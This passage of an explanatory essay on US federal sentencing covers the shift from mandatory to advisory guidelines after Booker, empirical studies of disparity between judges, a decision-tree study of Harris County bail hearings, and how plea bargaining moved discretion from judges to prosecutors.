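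Judges were meant to explain their departures from the guidelines, and the Commission was meant to use the explanations to refine the rules. In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told courts of appeals to defer to trial judges on departures. Many in Congress came to think that judges were departing too freely. In the PROTECT Act of 2003, Congress ordered courts of appeals to review departures without deference and told the Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer.

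### *Booker*

The mandatory system ended two years later over the role of juries, not the wisdom of the guidelines. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the maximum penalty for a crime. In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), it applied this rule to Washington State's sentencing guidelines. A judge there had exceeded the standard range after finding that the defendant acted with deliberate cruelty, which no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. The federal guidelines also depended on judges making such findings.

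A jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had also possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised his sentencing range from 210–262 months to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

*United States v. Booker* contains two holdings, each by a different five-to-four majority. Only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined both. The first, written by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that Booker's sentence violated his Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial because the guidelines were binding, so the judge's findings had raised the maximum sentence he could lawfully receive.

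The second holding was about the remedy. The Court could have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to find the facts, or struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had served on the first Sentencing Commission, wrote for the majority that chose the second option. He asked which system Congress would have preferred if it could not have the one it enacted. Congress had wanted sentences to reflect what defendants actually did, and judges often learn this from a report that a probation officer writes after the verdict. Under the first option, juries would have had to decide many intricate questions, and prosecutors would have gained power by choosing which facts to charge. Stevens dissented from this part because he thought that Congress cared most about binding rules and that juries could find the necessary facts.

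Making the guidelines advisory gave judges more power, but it cured the violation of the jury right because a judge's findings no longer raised the maximum sentence. If the shop robber goes to trial and the jury finds only that he committed robbery, his range at level 20 is 33 to 41 months. If the judge then finds that he brandished a gun, the range becomes 57 to 71 months. Under binding guidelines, that finding raises the maximum from 41 months to 71. Under advisory guidelines, the maximum is the statutory 20 years whatever the judge finds. But the judge can still make the same finding on the same evidence and impose the same 71 months, so the remedy didn't give juries much of a role in sentencing.

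### What "advisory" came to mean

After *Booker*, courts of appeals had to decide whether a sentence was reasonable, and the Supreme Court explained how over the next few years. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), it allowed them to presume that a sentence within a correctly calculated range is reasonable. The Court reasoned that the judge and the Commission pursue the same statutory aims, "the one, at retail, the other at wholesale", so a sentence they agree on is probably sound. Only courts of appeals may apply this presumption.

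*Gall*, decided later that year, covered sentences outside the range. The Court rejected the percentage test and told courts of appeals to review every sentence under the same deferential standard, however far it falls from the range. This undid most of what remained of Congress's 2003 effort.

*Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day as *Gall*, gave judges still more discretion. The guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. Derrick Kimbrough's range was 228 to 270 months, but it would have been 97 to 106 if all of his cocaine had been powder. The judge thought the ratio was unjust and sentenced him to 180 months, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence. In *Spears v. United States* (2009), the Court added that a judge could replace the ratio with another, such as 20 to 1.

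The judge in Gall relied on facts about the defendant, but a judge who rejects the ratio may find nothing unusual about the defendant and simply disagree with the rule. This goes further than Aristotle's equity, in which the judge completes the lawgiver's work. It also makes sentencing less consistent, since two judges in one courthouse can now use different ratios for identical cases. The Court left open the possibility of closer review when a judge departs from the range in an ordinary case only because of such a disagreement, but it did not require this for crack, where the Commission itself had criticized the ratio.

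A recent case shows how much freedom judges now have. Tymkovich (2026), in *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals*, an opinion for a federal court of appeals, recounts that Moon Seals pleaded guilty to twelve counts over threats to members of Congress and their families. His offense level was 20 and his criminal history category was the lowest, so his guidelines range was 33 to 41 months, too high for probation. The prosecutors, the probation office and the defense all asked for probation anyway, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". When the guidelines were mandatory, the judge would have needed a recognized ground for departure to grant even a unanimous request. Within days, Moon Seals threatened a former federal official. We can't tell from one bad outcome how often such judgments go wrong, but it is the kind of risk that people who favor binding rules have in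 mind.

### The 2025 amendment

After *Booker*, the manual came to describe sentencing in three steps. The judge calculated the range, considered the departures listed in the manual, and then considered the broader factors in the statute, which include "the history and characteristics of the defendant". A sentence outside the range based only on the statute was called a variance. Judges increasingly preferred variances, partly because the Supreme Court held in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) that variances, unlike departures, did not require advance notice to the parties. In fiscal year 2024, judges used variances in 32 percent of sentencings and departures in 4 percent, according to the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025).

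On November 1, 2025, the Commission removed the second step. It deleted nearly all the departures, along with its policy statements on defendants' personal characteristics, but kept a provision for people who help the government prosecute others. The Commission said its main reasons were to simplify the manual and to reduce the tension between the manual and the statute. Congress had told the Commission that education, job skills, employment record, family ties and community ties were generally inappropriate reasons for recommending prison or a longer term. Those limits bind the Commission but not judges, who may consider nearly anything about a defendant. The Commission said it intended the change to be "outcome neutral", since a judge who would have departed because of some fact can still vary for the same reason.

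In *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, whose title recalls Frankel's complaint, Meixner (2026) is much less comfortable with the result. Meixner argues that the guidelines weighed nearly every aspect of the offense but almost entirely neglected the harder half of sentencing, which is how to take account of things like a traumatic upbringing or a history of untreated mental illness. For years the Commission told judges that such things should not matter in most cases. It now offers no guidance on them, which leaves judges with total discretion over half of the decision.

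The Commission can fairly reply that the old guidance mostly discouraged judges from relying on offender characteristics, and that judges were already working around it. *No More Math Without Subtraction*, a critique of the earlier restrictions on mitigating facts, describes commentary that warned judges not to give these characteristics "excessive weight". A defendant with a strong case for mercy may be better off without that warning. But this does not answer Meixner's point about consistency. If the shop robber has an untreated mental illness, one judge may think him less to blame and shorten the sentence, while another thinks him more dangerous and lengthens it. The statute requires both judges to consider his history but does not specify whether it should raise or lower the sentence. Congress's restrictions did not force the Commission to stay silent on this. Mental condition is not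 among the five matters Congress called generally inappropriate, and Congress specifically told the Commission to consider whether it was relevant.

### The 2026 amendments

The Commission sent its next amendments to Congress on April 30, 2026, and they will take effect on November 1 unless Congress passes a law to stop them. They don't change the two-step procedure or any range in the table, and they add no guidance on defendants' backgrounds. A new introduction to the table sets out when a judge may choose probation or another alternative to prison. The Commission added it partly because its research had found demographic disparities in the initial decision whether to imprison someone.

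The other changes are mostly minor cleanup. The Commission deleted 26 of the manual's 298 specific offense characteristics, the facts that raise or lower an offense level, because no court had applied them in five years. It also combined five guidelines on sentencing for multiple counts into one, and estimated that 93 percent of the nearly 11,000 such cases in fiscal 2024 would have the same result.

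It also adjusted the dollar thresholds for inflation. In robbery cases, the first increase for the amount taken now begins above $25,000 instead of $20,000. If the shop robber had taken $22,000, his level would have been 23 under the old threshold and 22 under the new one, and the bottom of his range would have fallen from 46 months to 41.

The Supreme Court is also considering how much authority the Commission has over the meaning of its own rules. In October 2026 the justices heard argument on whether judges must defer to the commentary in which the Commission interprets the guidelines. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, they appeared skeptical of the arguments against deference, and some worried that thousands of prisoners would ask courts to reconsider their sentences. Without deference, courts would have more room to read the same guideline differently,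 as they did for years in cases where robbers pointed guns.

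## How inconsistent are judges, and did the guidelines change that?

Frankel complained that a defendant's sentence depended on which judge he got. That is hard to check because only one judge sentences each defendant. Researchers have instead given many judges the same case file, or compared judges who were assigned cases at random. Both methods measure inter-judge disparity, meaning differences in outcome caused by which judge is assigned to the case.

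### The same file, fifty judges

The best-known study of the first kind, which Frankel helped organize, is from 1974. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center mailed reports on the same twenty defendants to 50 federal trial judges in the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and asked what sentences they would impose. In one case the answers ran from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison plus a $65,000 fine. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, add that the judges disagreed throughout the range, so a few extreme judges do not account for the spread.

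The study also found that a handful of judges were consistently harsh or lenient, but most gave sentences of about the same average length and disagreed about which defendants deserved the long ones. This result is less famous but matters more for what came later. *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) describes a later exercise in which 264 federal judges showed the same pattern. Differences in the judges' general severity, which *Noise* calls level noise, explained 21 percent of the variance in prison terms. Their disagreements over particular kinds of case, which it calls pattern noise, explained more.

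Exercises like these probably exaggerate how much judges disagree. The judges met no defendant, heard no lawyers and knew that nobody would go to prison because of their answers. The 1974 instructions also did not mention parole, so some judges seem to have given the time they wanted the defendant to serve, while others gave a longer sentence that they expected a parole board to cut.

### Assignment by lot

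Real cases avoid these problems. Most federal courthouses assign them at random so that lawyers cannot choose their judge. Some clerks have drawn judges' names from a deck of cards, which they shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax to prevent tampering.

The lottery works like random assignment in a drug trial. If chance decides which patients get the drug, the treated and untreated groups will be about equally ill on average, so a large difference afterwards must come from the drug. Similarly, two judges who each draw several hundred cases will get about the same mix of first offenders and armed robbers. If one judge's sentences average 40 months and the other's 30, and the gap is bigger than chance would produce, the difference comes from the judges.

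In 1991, the Sentencing Commission compared sentences from before and after the guidelines. Unlike researchers who use the lottery, it had to decide which facts ought to affect a sentence, and it matched defendants on the facts that the guidelines treat as relevant. Among unarmed bank robbers with prior convictions, it found that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences had shrunk from 138 months to 26. Anderson and colleagues object that the Commission had in effect defined disparity as deviation from the guidelines, so its study could show little more than that judges had begun to follow them.

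The drawback of the lottery is that researchers can compare only averages. Suppose one judge gives every fraud defendant 1 year and every drug defendant 5, and another does the reverse. If they hear equal numbers of each, both average 3 years and the measured disparity is zero, even though every defendant would have received a sentence four years longer or shorter from the other judge. The 1974 results suggest that real judges differ partly in this way, so Hofer and colleagues call the gap between averages the "tip of the iceberg". The method can also miss differences between prosecutors, because those differences affect all the judges' averages equally if each prosecutor appears before every judge.

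### Before and after 1987

Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases filed between July 1981 and December 1993 in 26 federal court offices. They interviewed clerks about how each office assigned cases, and dropped offices where some judges had suspiciously many drug or fraud cases. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because clerks assign cases at random before anyone knows who will be convicted.

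Anderson and colleagues also had to allow for chance, because two judges with identical views will still end up with slightly different average sentences. Before this adjustment, the expected difference between two judges in the same office in 1986–87 was about 31 percent of the average sentence. After the adjustment, it was 17 percent, or 4.9 months. For 1988–93, the adjusted figure was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap fell by about a third as a share of the average sentence but only a fifth in months, because the average sentence had grown from 29 months to 35.

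Hofer and colleagues compared sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95, when the guidelines were in full effect. In their most direct comparison, which followed the same 42 judges in nine cities, the share of total variation in sentences due to the judge fell from 2.32 percent to 1.24 percent. In a wider comparison of 41 cities, where many of the judges had changed, it fell from 2.40 percent to 1.64 percent.

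| Study and measure | Before the guidelines | Under mandatory guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: expected difference between two judges | 17% (4.9 months) | 11% (3.9 months) |
| Hofer and colleagues, same judges in nine cities: judge's share of variation | 2.32% (7.87 months) | 1.24% (7.61 months) |
| Hofer and colleagues, all judges in 41 cities: judge's share of variation | 2.40% (8.89 months) | 1.64% (9.69 months) |

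Even a 2 percent share of the variance can mean a difference of months, because variance is measured in squared months. In the nine cities before the guidelines, the standard deviation of sentences was about 52 months, so the variance was about 2,670. The judges' 2.32 percent of that is 62, and the square root of 62 is 7.87. A typical defendant's sentence was therefore 7.87 months longer or shorter depending on which judge was assigned. Anderson and colleagues similarly note that education explains only a small part of the variation in wages, yet average wages can still differ greatly between education levels.

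The same arithmetic explains why the difference between judges in months barely changed while their share of the variation nearly halved. Sentences became longer and more spread out, with the standard deviation rising to about 68 months, so judges accounted for a smaller share of a larger total. In the 41 cities, the difference in months rose slightly. Someone who measures fairness relative to sentence length will therefore see an improvement, but a defendant who counts the extra days he serves because of bad luck may see none.

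Earlier work by the economist Joel Waldfogel shows how much can depend on this choice. Waldfogel measured disparity between judges in months in New Haven, Manhattan and San Francisco, and found that it roughly doubled in New Haven and Manhattan from just before the guidelines to the transition to them. Hofer and colleagues got the same result in months with their own data, but when they used shares of variance, disparity had fallen in all three cities.

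The overall figures also combine crimes with different trends. In the 41 cities, the judge's share of the variation in sentences fell from 7.5 to 4.6 percent for drug crimes, but rose from 15.8 to 18.9 percent for robbery and from 5.9 to 10.4 percent for immigration crimes. The shares for individual crimes are larger than the overall share partly because, in the overall figure, a judge's leniency toward one crime cancels out severity toward another.

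Hofer and colleagues were most troubled by the growing differences between cities. The share of variation in sentences associated with the city rose from 1.8 percent to 5.6 percent, almost entirely because of drug cases. Cases aren't randomly assigned to cities, so the increase may reflect crimes that came to differ more from place to place. But if local prosecutors and courts were adapting to the guidelines in different ways, some of the disparity that the guidelines removed within courthouses may have reappeared between them.

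It is also uncertain how much of the drop in disparity the guidelines caused. Congress passed long mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, which would have narrowed the differences between judges even without the guidelines. Measured disparity had also already dropped among cases from 1988 and 1989, although judges applied the guidelines in only about half of them. The earlier disparity was also partly nominal, because before 1987 the parole commission used its own grid to decide when to release prisoners, which evened out some of the differences between judges. The Sentencing Commission's 1991 study found less variation in announced sentences in all eight of its groups of matched defendants, but a statistically significant reduction in the variation in expected time served in only three.

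### After *Booker*

If binding guidelines had reduced disparity, making them advisory should have brought some of it back. The legal scholar Ryan Scott looked for this in the sentences of ten judges in the Boston courthouse. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) reports his finding that the judge's effect on sentence length had almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the more lenient and the harsher judges now differed by more than two years on average. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as they had before *Booker*, in roughly 16 percent of cases, while others did so in as many as 53 percent.

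Ten judges in one building might be unusual, so Yang studied judges nationwide. The published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), links almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and finds that disparities doubled after the guidelines became advisory. The 2013 draft, which had a sample of over 600,000, reports the change in months. Being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, which means harsher than about five colleagues in six, added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

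These figures in months can't be compared with those in the table, because the studies count different cases and allow for chance differently. It is more useful to compare earlier and later years within one study. Those comparisons suggest that relative disparity fell when Congress made the guidelines binding and rose when the Court ended that requirement. This makes it less likely that an unrelated trend caused the fall in the late 1980s.

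Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. Experienced judges may have kept using the old ranges out of habit or conviction. If so, the full effect of making the guidelines advisory would appear only as those judges retired.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), which covers 30 cities, measures disparity differently. It calculates each sentence's percentage distance from the bottom of its guideline range, averages these distances for each judge, and compares the result with the average for all judges in the same city. If the shop robber with a range of 41 to 51 months got 36 months, his sentence would count as 12 percent below the minimum. This method accounts for how serious each judge's cases were, so it depends less on cases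 being assigned perfectly at random. But it starts from the range the judge has already calculated, so two judges who disagreed about whether the robber had brandished his gun could give him very different sentences and both score zero.

TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that collects federal records, compared the sentences of 885 judges in more than 370,000 cases from 2007 to 2011, according to Leonetti (2017), in *De Facto Mandatory*. In over half of the courthouses, judges' typical sentences differed by more than chance could explain. The comparison covers only years after *Booker*, so it shows that disparity exists but not whether it grew. TRAC has since compiled reports on 873 judges, and acknowledges that many factors besides the judge affect sentences.

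### Are some of the differences warranted?

A defender of discretion can object that judges are supposed to differ. Reasonable people disagree about what prison is for, and a judge who acts on a sincere view of its purpose isn't deciding arbitrarily. In the exercise with 264 judges, those who cared most about deterring crime and keeping offenders off the streets gave sentences at least ten months longer than the others.

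Random assignment answers part of this objection. Differences between cases can justify different sentences, but judges who draw from the same pool get the same mix of cases, so differences between defendants can't explain a gap between the judges' average sentences. A defendant assigned to the harsher judge gets a longer sentence by chance, even though both judges are sincere.

But as with the audit of insurance underwriters, we can't tell from a gap between two judges which of them should change. If one judge gives shorter sentences to people who left a conspiracy early, as Gall did, and another never does, a rule that made both ignore early withdrawal would remove the disparity, but both might then get every such case wrong. Anderson and colleagues accept that uniform sentences can be unjust and warn against treating their results as a simple vindication of the guidelines.

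The size of the gap matters too. Most people would accept that a range of sentences is defensible for the same crime, perhaps 30 to 36 months in a middling case. A difference of four or five months could fall within that range, but the average gap of two years in Boston is too wide, as is the difference between 3 years and 20.

### Bail hearings in Harris County

The federal studies measure how much judges differ from one another, but not whether each judge follows a pattern. Manchanda and colleagues looked for such patterns in 22,361 misdemeanor bail hearings before 21 Harris County magistrates between 2020 and 2025. Magistrates either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, or required money bail. They granted personal bonds in 17.5 percent of these cases. The study excluded people whom pretrial staff and a magistrate had already agreed to release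 without a hearing, so its cases were harder than average.

For each magistrate, the researchers fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, at most five per decision, about factors such as the defendant's age, pending cases and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the magistrate's decisions. The trees did more than always guess "no bond". Magistrate 4's tree, for example, was right about 92 percent of the time overall and scored 93 percent when the researchers gave releases and refusals equal weight.

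These scores overstate the trees' accuracy because the researchers first excluded the hardest cases to predict. For each magistrate, they generated a large collection of simple trees, all about equally accurate, and removed every case that no tree in the collection got right. This removed about 18 percent of all cases, ranging from 2 to 33 percent for individual magistrates. Before the removal, the best tree for Magistrate 4 was right only 66 percent of the time. The finding that simple rules describe most magistrates well therefore applies only to the remaining cases, which were most of their cases.

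The researchers called the remaining cases "unexplainable", then read the records for a sample of 100 and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond, and the data recorded a release although the magistrate had argued against it in the notes. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, but in Harris County's data this looks like an ordinary failure to appear. The rest depended on details that came out at the hearing but had no field in the data, such as the severity of the violence in the two family assaults described earlier.

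Manchanda and colleagues treat all three kinds as noise in the data, which is reasonable for fitting a model, but only the clerical errors are mistakes. A magistrate who excuses a missed court date because the defendant was locked up in another county is exercising individualized judgment. Still, the written reasons don't prove that the magistrates were consistent, because a magistrate can nearly always find something in a file to cite, and the researchers did not check whether the same fact led to the same result in other cases.

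Each magistrate's pattern was also largely personal. Age mattered for all 21, but they differed widely in what else they considered. Trees that described Magistrate 16 were wrong in about 6 percent of that magistrate's own cases and far more often in the cases of Magistrates 1 and 8. Sometimes the researchers could pinpoint where two magistrates differed. For example, among defendants aged 24 or younger who were charged with assaulting a family member and had at most one earlier warrant, the trees for Magistrates 4 and 7 predicted opposite results in 305 of 326 cases.

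The figures given earlier, 76 percent agreement within one magistrate's cases and about 55 percent between magistrates, come from comparing actual decisions rather than predictions. The researchers matched a case with two similar ones, one heard by the same magistrate and one by a colleague. The right baseline for these figures is not obvious. The researchers describe 55 percent as close to random guessing, but two magistrates who each refused bond in 82.5 percent of cases without looking at the file would agree 71 percent of the time. Agreement as low as 55 percent probably means some magistrates release far more people than others.

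The 76 percent is probably too high as a measure of a magistrate's consistency, because it also leaves out the "unexplainable" cases. Unlike the federal studies, this comparison does not rely on a lottery, and two cases that look similar in the data may differ in ways that only the magistrates knew about. But such hidden differences should reduce agreement within one magistrate's cases as well as between magistrates, so they cannot easily explain why agreement between magistrates is 21 points lower.

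## Where did discretion go when judges lost it?

Judges share decisions about prison time with prosecutors, who choose the charges and negotiate guilty pleas, and with the Sentencing Commission, which decided which facts the table would count. According to the hydraulic displacement thesis, discretion taken from one official moves to another. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) quotes the legal scholar Stephanos Bibas, who compared the criminal justice system to a toothpaste tube, in which departures squeezed out of the judge's end turn up at the prosecutor's.

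In 1976, well before the guidelines took effect, the legal scholar Franklin Zimring warned that limiting judges and abolishing parole, while leaving prosecutors alone, would let prosecutors dominate sentencing. He thought it might be better to keep discretion divided among prosecutors, judges and parole boards, since they could offset each other. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), in *Booker Rules*, add that a 1979 study for the Federal Judicial Center made a similar forecast. Congress responded by telling the Commission to advise judges on when to accept plea agreements. Frase (2018), in *A Consumers’ Guide to Sentencing Reform*, concludes that some reforms bore out Zimring's warning and others avoided the problem.

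Prosecutors gained power more than discretion. Starr and Rehavi note that prosecutors could already charge almost as they liked before 1987. After that, their choices did more to determine the sentence.

### One robbery, four sentences

The shop robber from the earlier example faced 41 to 51 months after pleading guilty. That range applies if the judge counts the gun as a fact about the robbery, but the prosecutor has other options, such as leaving the gun out of the plea agreement. If nobody corrects the omission, the offense level falls from 22 to 17, and the range falls to 24 to 30 months.

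If the prosecutor charges the gun as a separate crime, the defendant faces a mandatory minimum of five years for carrying a gun during a violent crime, or seven years for brandishing it, on top of the robbery sentence. The guidelines then drop the five levels for the gun so that it does not count twice.

| How the prosecutor handles the gun | Range for the robbery | Minimum for the gun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
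| Leaves it out of the agreed facts | 24–30 months | None | 24–30 months |
| Includes it as a fact about the robbery | 41–51 months | None | 41–51 months |
| Charges him separately with carrying it | 24–30 months | 60 months | 84–90 months |
| Charges him separately with brandishing it | 24–30 months | 84 months | 108–114 months |

The robber did the same thing in all four rows, and the table always gives the same result for the same facts. Yet the lowest total in the last row is four and a half times the lowest in the first. *Booker* lets a judge go below 41 months in the second row, but the judge still can't give less than seven years for brandishing the gun, because that mandatory minimum comes from a statute.

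Before the guidelines, a judge who thought the charges understated the crime could impose a longer sentence to compensate. *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Schulhofer and Nagel, 1989) gives the example of a man indicted for six bank robberies who pleads guilty to three. The judge could once consider all six when choosing a sentence, but under the guidelines, dropping three counts effectively removed them from the calculation.

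The Commission tried to limit this power by requiring judges to count much of what a defendant actually did, including conduct that the prosecutor never charged. A judge who learns about the robber's gun from the probation officer should add the five levels, whatever the plea agreement says. But in a 1996 survey cited by Starr and Rehavi, only 8 percent of judges said they looked beyond the facts in a plea agreement somewhat or very frequently, and 25 percent said they never did. In the same survey, about three quarters of judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

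### Testing the thesis in the states

Minnesota is a good place to look for a shift of discretion from judges to prosecutors because its 1980 guidelines tightly controlled judges but did not restrict prosecutors. Under the guidelines, both the decision to imprison someone and the length of the term were based on only the seriousness of the conviction offense and the offender's record. In *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, Miethe (1987) compared 1,273 felons convicted in eight counties in 1978 with 1,369 from the first eighteen months of the guidelines and 1,738 from the following year.

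Miethe reasoned that if discretion had moved to prosecutors, they would have bargained more often, and a defendant's sex, race, marital status and employment would have become better predictors of who got a bargain. The results did not support this, and Miethe concluded that such displacement is "not inevitable". One possible reason is that prosecutors work every day with the same judges and defense lawyers, whose expectations restrain them even where the law does not.

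The state's own evaluation, which Schulhofer and Nagel summarize, found that bargaining had changed form. Between 1978 and 1982, agreements about the sentence fell from 60 to 26 percent of cases, while agreements about the charges rose from 21 to 31 percent. In the second-largest county, sentence bargains almost disappeared and charge bargains tripled, but little changed in the largest county.

Both findings can be right. Lawyers may have started bargaining over charges because the guidelines now controlled sentences, without treating unemployed or minority defendants any worse than before. Miethe considered unequal treatment the more important test, because bargaining might increase just because courts get busier. But prosecutors could gain a lot of power without using it more unequally than before. Miethe's study also covered only people who were convicted, so it could not detect favoritism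 in deciding whom to charge at all.

Counting bargains can also mislead because some shorten sentences far more than others. *Measuring and Explaining Charge Bargaining* (2007) estimated how much prison time they saved. It compared counties in Maryland, where the guidelines were voluntary, with counties in Washington State, where judges had to follow them unless they had grounds to depart. Prosecutors reduced felonies to misdemeanors more often in the Maryland counties, but those reductions made a bigger difference to sentences in Washington's King County. The study's estimates contradict Miethe's and suggest that strict guidelines give prosecutors substantially more control. But it compared only two states at one time, and they may differ in more than their guidelines.

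### How federal prosecutors bargained

Schulhofer and Nagel, who was a member of the Sentencing Commission, interviewed people in four federal districts, not chosen at random, about the first fifteen months of the guidelines. They found that lawyers followed the guidelines in most cases, but that some prosecutors in all four districts got around them.

In charge bargaining, a prosecutor drops charges the evidence would support, or replaces them with a lesser one. In one case, two men conspired to distribute ten kilograms of cocaine. The leader pleaded guilty to conspiring to possess the drug, and his sentencing range fell from 78–97 months to 0–6 months.

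In fact bargaining, the charge may stay the same while the two sides agree on a milder version of what happened. In one case, defendants told an undercover agent they were going to steal "six bricks" of cocaine from a car. The car contained six kilograms, but they said they had expected six pounds, which is less than half as much. The prosecutor accepted this to get a guilty plea, but admitted that six kilograms would have been easy to prove at trial. The change lowered the offense level by four and avoided a mandatory minimum.

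For a short time, lawyers could also bargain over dates, because the guidelines applied only to crimes committed after November 1, 1987. One defendant in a large drug operation pleaded guilty to 84 counts from before that date and got 12 years with the possibility of parole. If the prosecutor had charged a conspiracy that continued past that date, the sentencing range would have been 20 to 24 years without parole.

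Probation officers caught some of these agreements. Lawyers who understated drug quantities soon found that an accurate presentence report could undo the deal. But the officers depended heavily on the prosecutor's written account of the crime, and at one site they noticed that these accounts, once long and lurid, had become very brief. Even a judge who discovered the truth might not be able to act on it. In one case, the government implied that a woman had only let a worker store marijuana in her garage. The judge read in the file that it had been seized from her bedroom closet, but still granted a reduction for a minimal role because the government had offered too little proof that her role was larger.

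Prosecutors often bargained because they thought the guideline sentence was too harsh. An addict with two earlier convictions for selling small amounts of crack faced about 22 to 27 years for selling a few grams more. Defendants like this were often eager to inform on others for a shorter sentence, but knew nothing useful. Some prosecutors reduced the charges anyway. They exercised individualized judgment, much as judges had before 1987, but they represented one side of the case and did not have to give reasons in public. Other prosecutors refused to do the same, so the outcome could depend on which prosecutor a defendant got.

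Evasion was more common where the guidelines called for longer sentences than local judges had been giving. This may help explain why Hofer and colleagues found growing differences between cities even as judges within a city became more alike. Schulhofer and Nagel could not say how common evasion was in the first fifteen months. Lynch (2019) reports in *Booker Circumvention?* that their later research, which continued until 1993, put it at 20 to 35 percent of cases.

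### Who gets charged with a mandatory minimum?

Bargaining shows that prosecutors had power over sentences, but it doesn't show whether they used it evenly. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) linked the records of four federal agencies to follow Black and white male citizens from arrest to sentence. The men were arrested between 2006 and 2008, mainly for violent crimes, fraud and other property crimes, and weapons and public order offenses.

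Most of the large difference in average sentences came from differences in arrest offense, criminal record and other characteristics that existed before prosecutors filed charges. Among otherwise similar men, Black men's sentences were still about 9 percent longer than white men's, or about 10 percent longer in an earlier version of the study. Adding drug cases raised the gap to nearly 13 percent. Rehavi and Starr estimate that closing it would eventually reduce the number of Black men in federal prison, then about 95,000, by 8,000 to 11,000.

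Rehavi and Starr found that the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black men as for comparable white men. This difference in initial charges could account for more than half of the unexplained gap in sentences. When they instead used judges' records of mandatory minimums at sentencing, which are more complete, the difference in mandatory minimums could account for nearly all of the gap.

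Outside drug cases, the gun statute from the robbery example mattered most. It gives prosecutors a lot of discretion when the connection between a gun and a crime is unclear, as when police find the gun in the trunk of a car. Starr and Rehavi retell a former U.S. attorney's story about an assistant who wanted to drop the gun charge against a drug dealer, explaining that the man had grown up on a farm and that "all good ol' boys have rifles". This was also individualized judgment, and it considered the defendant's background, but a Black dealer from a city probably would not have benefited from it.

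Rehavi and Starr do not claim to have proved discrimination, because the cases may differ in ways the records don't show. Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013), researchers on the Commission's staff, raise this objection in *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*. They point out that arrest records give the same code to a small fraud and a large one, and do not distinguish a gang's leader from a junior member. They also object that the main sample leaves out drug cases, which make up more than three quarters of federal cases with a mandatory minimum. Almost half of the people convicted of offenses with a minimum escape it by sentencing, usually because they helped the government or qualified for an exception for less serious offenders.

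The missing drug cases are a serious limitation, although the analyses that included them found effects in the same direction. Timing also limits what the study can show about the hydraulic thesis, because all of these arrests took place after *Booker* and nobody has comparable records from before 1987. The study is good evidence that prosecutors' decisions contribute to racial disparity, but it can't show whether the guidelines increased that contribution.

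### Bargaining after *Booker*

If prosecutors gain discretion when judges lose it, judges should get some of it back when the limits on them are loosened. Lynch interviewed judges, lawyers and others who worked in four federal districts and found that after *Booker* gave judges more freedom, prosecutors could use charges to limit how judges used it. Lawyers also negotiated with the judge's likely reaction in mind, and sentencing hearings became more individualized again in some places. Lynch concludes that lawyers and judges produced the new pattern of sentences together, and that it varied from district to district.

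The Commission's data contain little information about these negotiations. Judges must give detailed reasons for sentences outside the range but much less explanation for sentences inside it, and the Commission does not record what kind of plea agreement the parties reached. Reutter's *'Fictional Pleas' and 'Hidden Departures'* describes how the legal scholar Sam Merchant tried to fill this gap by reading the documents in 236 cases sentenced between 2016 and 2021. In all but two, the judge followed the parties' recommendation. In at least 26 percent of the child-abuse cases, the parties agreed on a guideline that Merchant thought was the wrong one for the crime, and the judge applied it.

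Reutter calls such a result a "hidden departure". The sentence looks compliant in the official data because it falls inside the range, but the parties have in effect departed from the guidelines by choosing the wrong range.

Merchant's cases were unusual because they involved state crimes committed in places under federal jurisdiction. Other readers might also disagree about which guideline was correct. Earlier research by the legal scholars Jeffrey Bellin and Jenna Turner, which Reutter also describes, found that judges departed from the parties' recommendations in about a third of cases, almost always to give a shorter sentence. Merchant estimates that about a quarter of the cases in the two sets combined involved an agreement that, if the judge accepted it, bound the judge to some aspect of the sentence.

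### What the Commission decided for everyone

Prosecutors decide one case at a time, but each of the Commission's choices affected every defendant it covered. The best-known example is crack cocaine. In 1986, Congress passed mandatory minimums that treated a gram of crack like 100 grams of powder, and the Commission extended this 100-to-1 ratio to the guideline ranges for other quantities. Two judges who applied the ratio to identical crack cases would get the same range, so a study of inter-judge disparity would find no problem. But Black defendants made up the great majority of people sentenced for crack, and the ratio gave them much longer ranges than people who sold the same weight of powder. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

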